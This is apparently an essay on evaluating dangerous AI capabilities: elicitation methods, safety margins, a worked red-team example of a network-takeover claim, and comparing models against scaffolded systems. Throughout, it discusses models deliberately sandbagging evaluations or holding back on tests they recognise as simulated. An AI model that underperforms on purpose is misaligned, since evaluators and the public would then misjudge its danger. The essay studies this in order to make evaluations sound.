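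Generalisation-bounding elicitation must account for a model that may do worse in the test than in later use. One method is to prompt a version of the model trained to help with any request. Evaluators then list the reasons the model might underperform, such as deliberate sandbagging, reluctance to cause harm, or a habit of imitating what a human would write, and argue that the training removed most of these and that the rest are unlikely. This works well for a general reluctance to cause harm, which would also appear during training and could be corrected there, but less well for sandbagging confined to a few important tests.

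The other method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability. This supports an upper bound only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training corrects this. Redwood Research describes ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task will be in the test set, in which case the training would contain no examples of the sandbagging it was meant to remove.

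Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can also set the target too low. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might abandon a strategy that suited it better.

Redwood Research's post argues that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, in which case prompting would be enough. That judgement is less reassuring for newer models. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Evaluators therefore can't assume that current models are incapable of targeted sandbagging, although METR's finding doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol held anything back.

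### Safety margins and unlimited elicitation

Redwood Research notes briefly that some underperformance remaining after elicitation is acceptable if a safety margin covers it. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of a set of tasks, and the evaluator thinks that better elicitation could add at most 20 percentage points. The developer should then pass a model only if it scores below 40%, and treat any higher score, or 40% itself, as a warning that the model needs further testing or stronger safeguards.

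The right margin is hard to choose. METR found almost no gain from moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code, whereas Project Zero raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of tests from 0.05 to 1.00. A margin of 95 points would fail every model in the example, even one that solved nothing. A margin of 20 points is reasonable only if the evaluator has dealt with the known causes of very large gaps, such as a missing tool or a very small token budget.

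Evaluators can also build the margin into the red team's resources. If they expect an attacker to spend $2,000, they can give the red team $4,000 and compare its result directly with the danger level. They then measure part of the effect of better elicitation instead of guessing it. This margin still does not cover methods that nobody on the red team thinks of.

A sceptic could reply that no margin is large enough, because there may always be an untried prompt or a better scaffold. On this view, if elicitation is unlimited, every negative result is worthless. Re-runs such as Project Zero's give some support to this objection.

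But unlimited elicitation would make positive results uninformative too. Harding and Sharadin's random program, choosing from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would need about 10⁴⁷ attempts on average to produce a particular ten-token answer. With unlimited attempts and a way to check each one, it would eventually succeed, so it would count as "capable" of the same task as the best model in the world. Unlimited training would also remove most of the differences between models. Evaluators can't use a definition that gives nearly every system the same capabilities to decide which ones are dangerous.

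Real users and attackers have limited skill, money and time, so evaluators can limit a claim to people with a given level of skill, budget and amount of time. Such a claim is less general than "the model cannot do this", but it is much harder to overturn. If a laboratory spends a million dollars and gets the model to do the task, the general claim is false, but it may still be true that one person with $2,000 cannot do so.

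### A claim tied to an actor, a budget and a period

This example is invented, but its red team is the same size as the one in Redwood Research's example. A developer wants to know whether a lone attacker could use its model to take over a company's computer network.

| | What the claim covers | What the red team gets |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person working alone, no more skilled than the contractors | 100 contractors, each working separately |
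| Model | One fixed version on the developer's servers | The same version, with further training not to refuse |
| Budget | 160 hours of work and $2,000 of model use | 160 hours of work and $4,000 of model use |
| Period | November 2026 to April 2027 | Tests in October 2026, and a smaller re-test in January |
| Task | Taking over a network of a stated design from outside | A newly built network of that design |

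If none of the contractors succeeds, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that a person like them, with the same resources and version of the model, has less than a 3% chance of taking over such a network during the period. This follows from the earlier rule that n failures put the success rate below about 3/n.

In this calculation, n is the number of people, not the number of attempts. If each contractor made 50 attempts, there would be 5,000 failures, which would seem to put the success rate below 0.06%. But one contractor's attempts share the same ideas and probably the same scaffold, so they are weak evidence of what somebody else would try. With ten contractors, the limit would be about 26% however many attempts they made (3/n is less accurate when n is this small). If all 100 worked together as one team, the developer would have only one independent result, and its argument would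 depend almost entirely on showing that the team was more capable than any lone attacker.

A 3% chance per person may still be too high. If 50 such people tried independently, there could be up to a 78% chance that at least one would succeed. The developer therefore needs to estimate how many people might try. To support a lower limit, it would need a larger test or stronger evidence of the contractors' greater skill.

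A single success would have raised the limit only slightly, from 3% to 4.7%. It would have mattered more as proof that the attack was possible, and the developer could have studied how it worked. Near misses are useful for the same reason. The developer can be more confident if nobody got past the first step than if ten people failed at the last one.

Several events could end the claim before April:

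- The developer releases a new version of the model, or someone steals the current one.
- The price of using the model falls by more than half, so that $2,000 buys more than the contractors had.
- Somebody publishes a much better scaffold, and the January re-test shows that it works.

The claim also assumes that the model did its best in the test. If it recognised that the network was simulated and held back, the contractors' failures would be weak evidence about an attack on a real one. Human-bounding elicitation cannot rule this out by itself, so the developer would also need evidence that the model was not sandbagging.

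Such a test would cost up to $2 million, made up of $1.6 million for 16,000 hours of contractors' work at $100 an hour and up to $400,000 for model use. A developer could save money by hiring fewer, better contractors, but the claim would then rely more on judgements about their skill and less on counting failures.

### Comparing models or whole systems

A claim about an attacker covers everything the attacker uses, including the scaffold. A claim that one model is better than another is narrower. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *“LLM Agent Performance” Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that reports often confuse the two. If two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark, the meaning of the 4-point difference depends on what the evaluators held fixed.

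| What the evaluators did | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|
| Ran both models with the same scaffold, tools and budget | In this set-up, one model outperformed the other |
| Put each model in its own optimised agent | Under these rules, one complete system outperformed the other |
| Tested one model or system under a stated range of conditions | Its score varied between these two values across those conditions |

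Zhu and colleagues liken the difference between the first two rows to the difference between comparing engines on a test bench and comparing lap times, which also depend on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy. They want leaderboards to rank models and complete systems separately. Developers could then get credit for a better scaffold without presenting it as a better model.

By this standard, testing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code against GPT-5 in Codex would compare systems. Results from running one company's model in another company's product are harder to interpret, because they may mostly reflect how well the model and product work together.

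Changes to a benchmark create a similar problem, since a new version can help some models more than others. Zhu and colleagues suggest running a few models or systems on both versions. If their scores all shift by about the same amount and their ranking does not change, readers can treat the two versions as a linked series. Otherwise, readers should not compare old scores with new ones.

Zhu and colleagues accept that a shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. Harding and Sharadin see this as a reason not to insist on identical conditions. They think a fair comparison should look for the conditions under which each model does best, even if that means using different prompts. But if evaluators optimise a separate scaffold for each model, Zhu and colleagues would call the result a comparison of systems rather than of models.

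A shared scaffold may under-elicit one of the models, and Starace's results on GAIA suggest that this can change which model ranks first. Optimising separately for each model avoids that problem, but the result then depends on how hard the evaluators worked on each one.

To compare two models, evaluators could hold the procedure fixed. One team would spend, say, 40 hours and the same computing budget on each model, then score both on the same held-out tasks. The result would show what that team could get from each model with equal effort. A team that knew one developer's models better might still get better results from them, so a second team with different experience should repeat the procedure.
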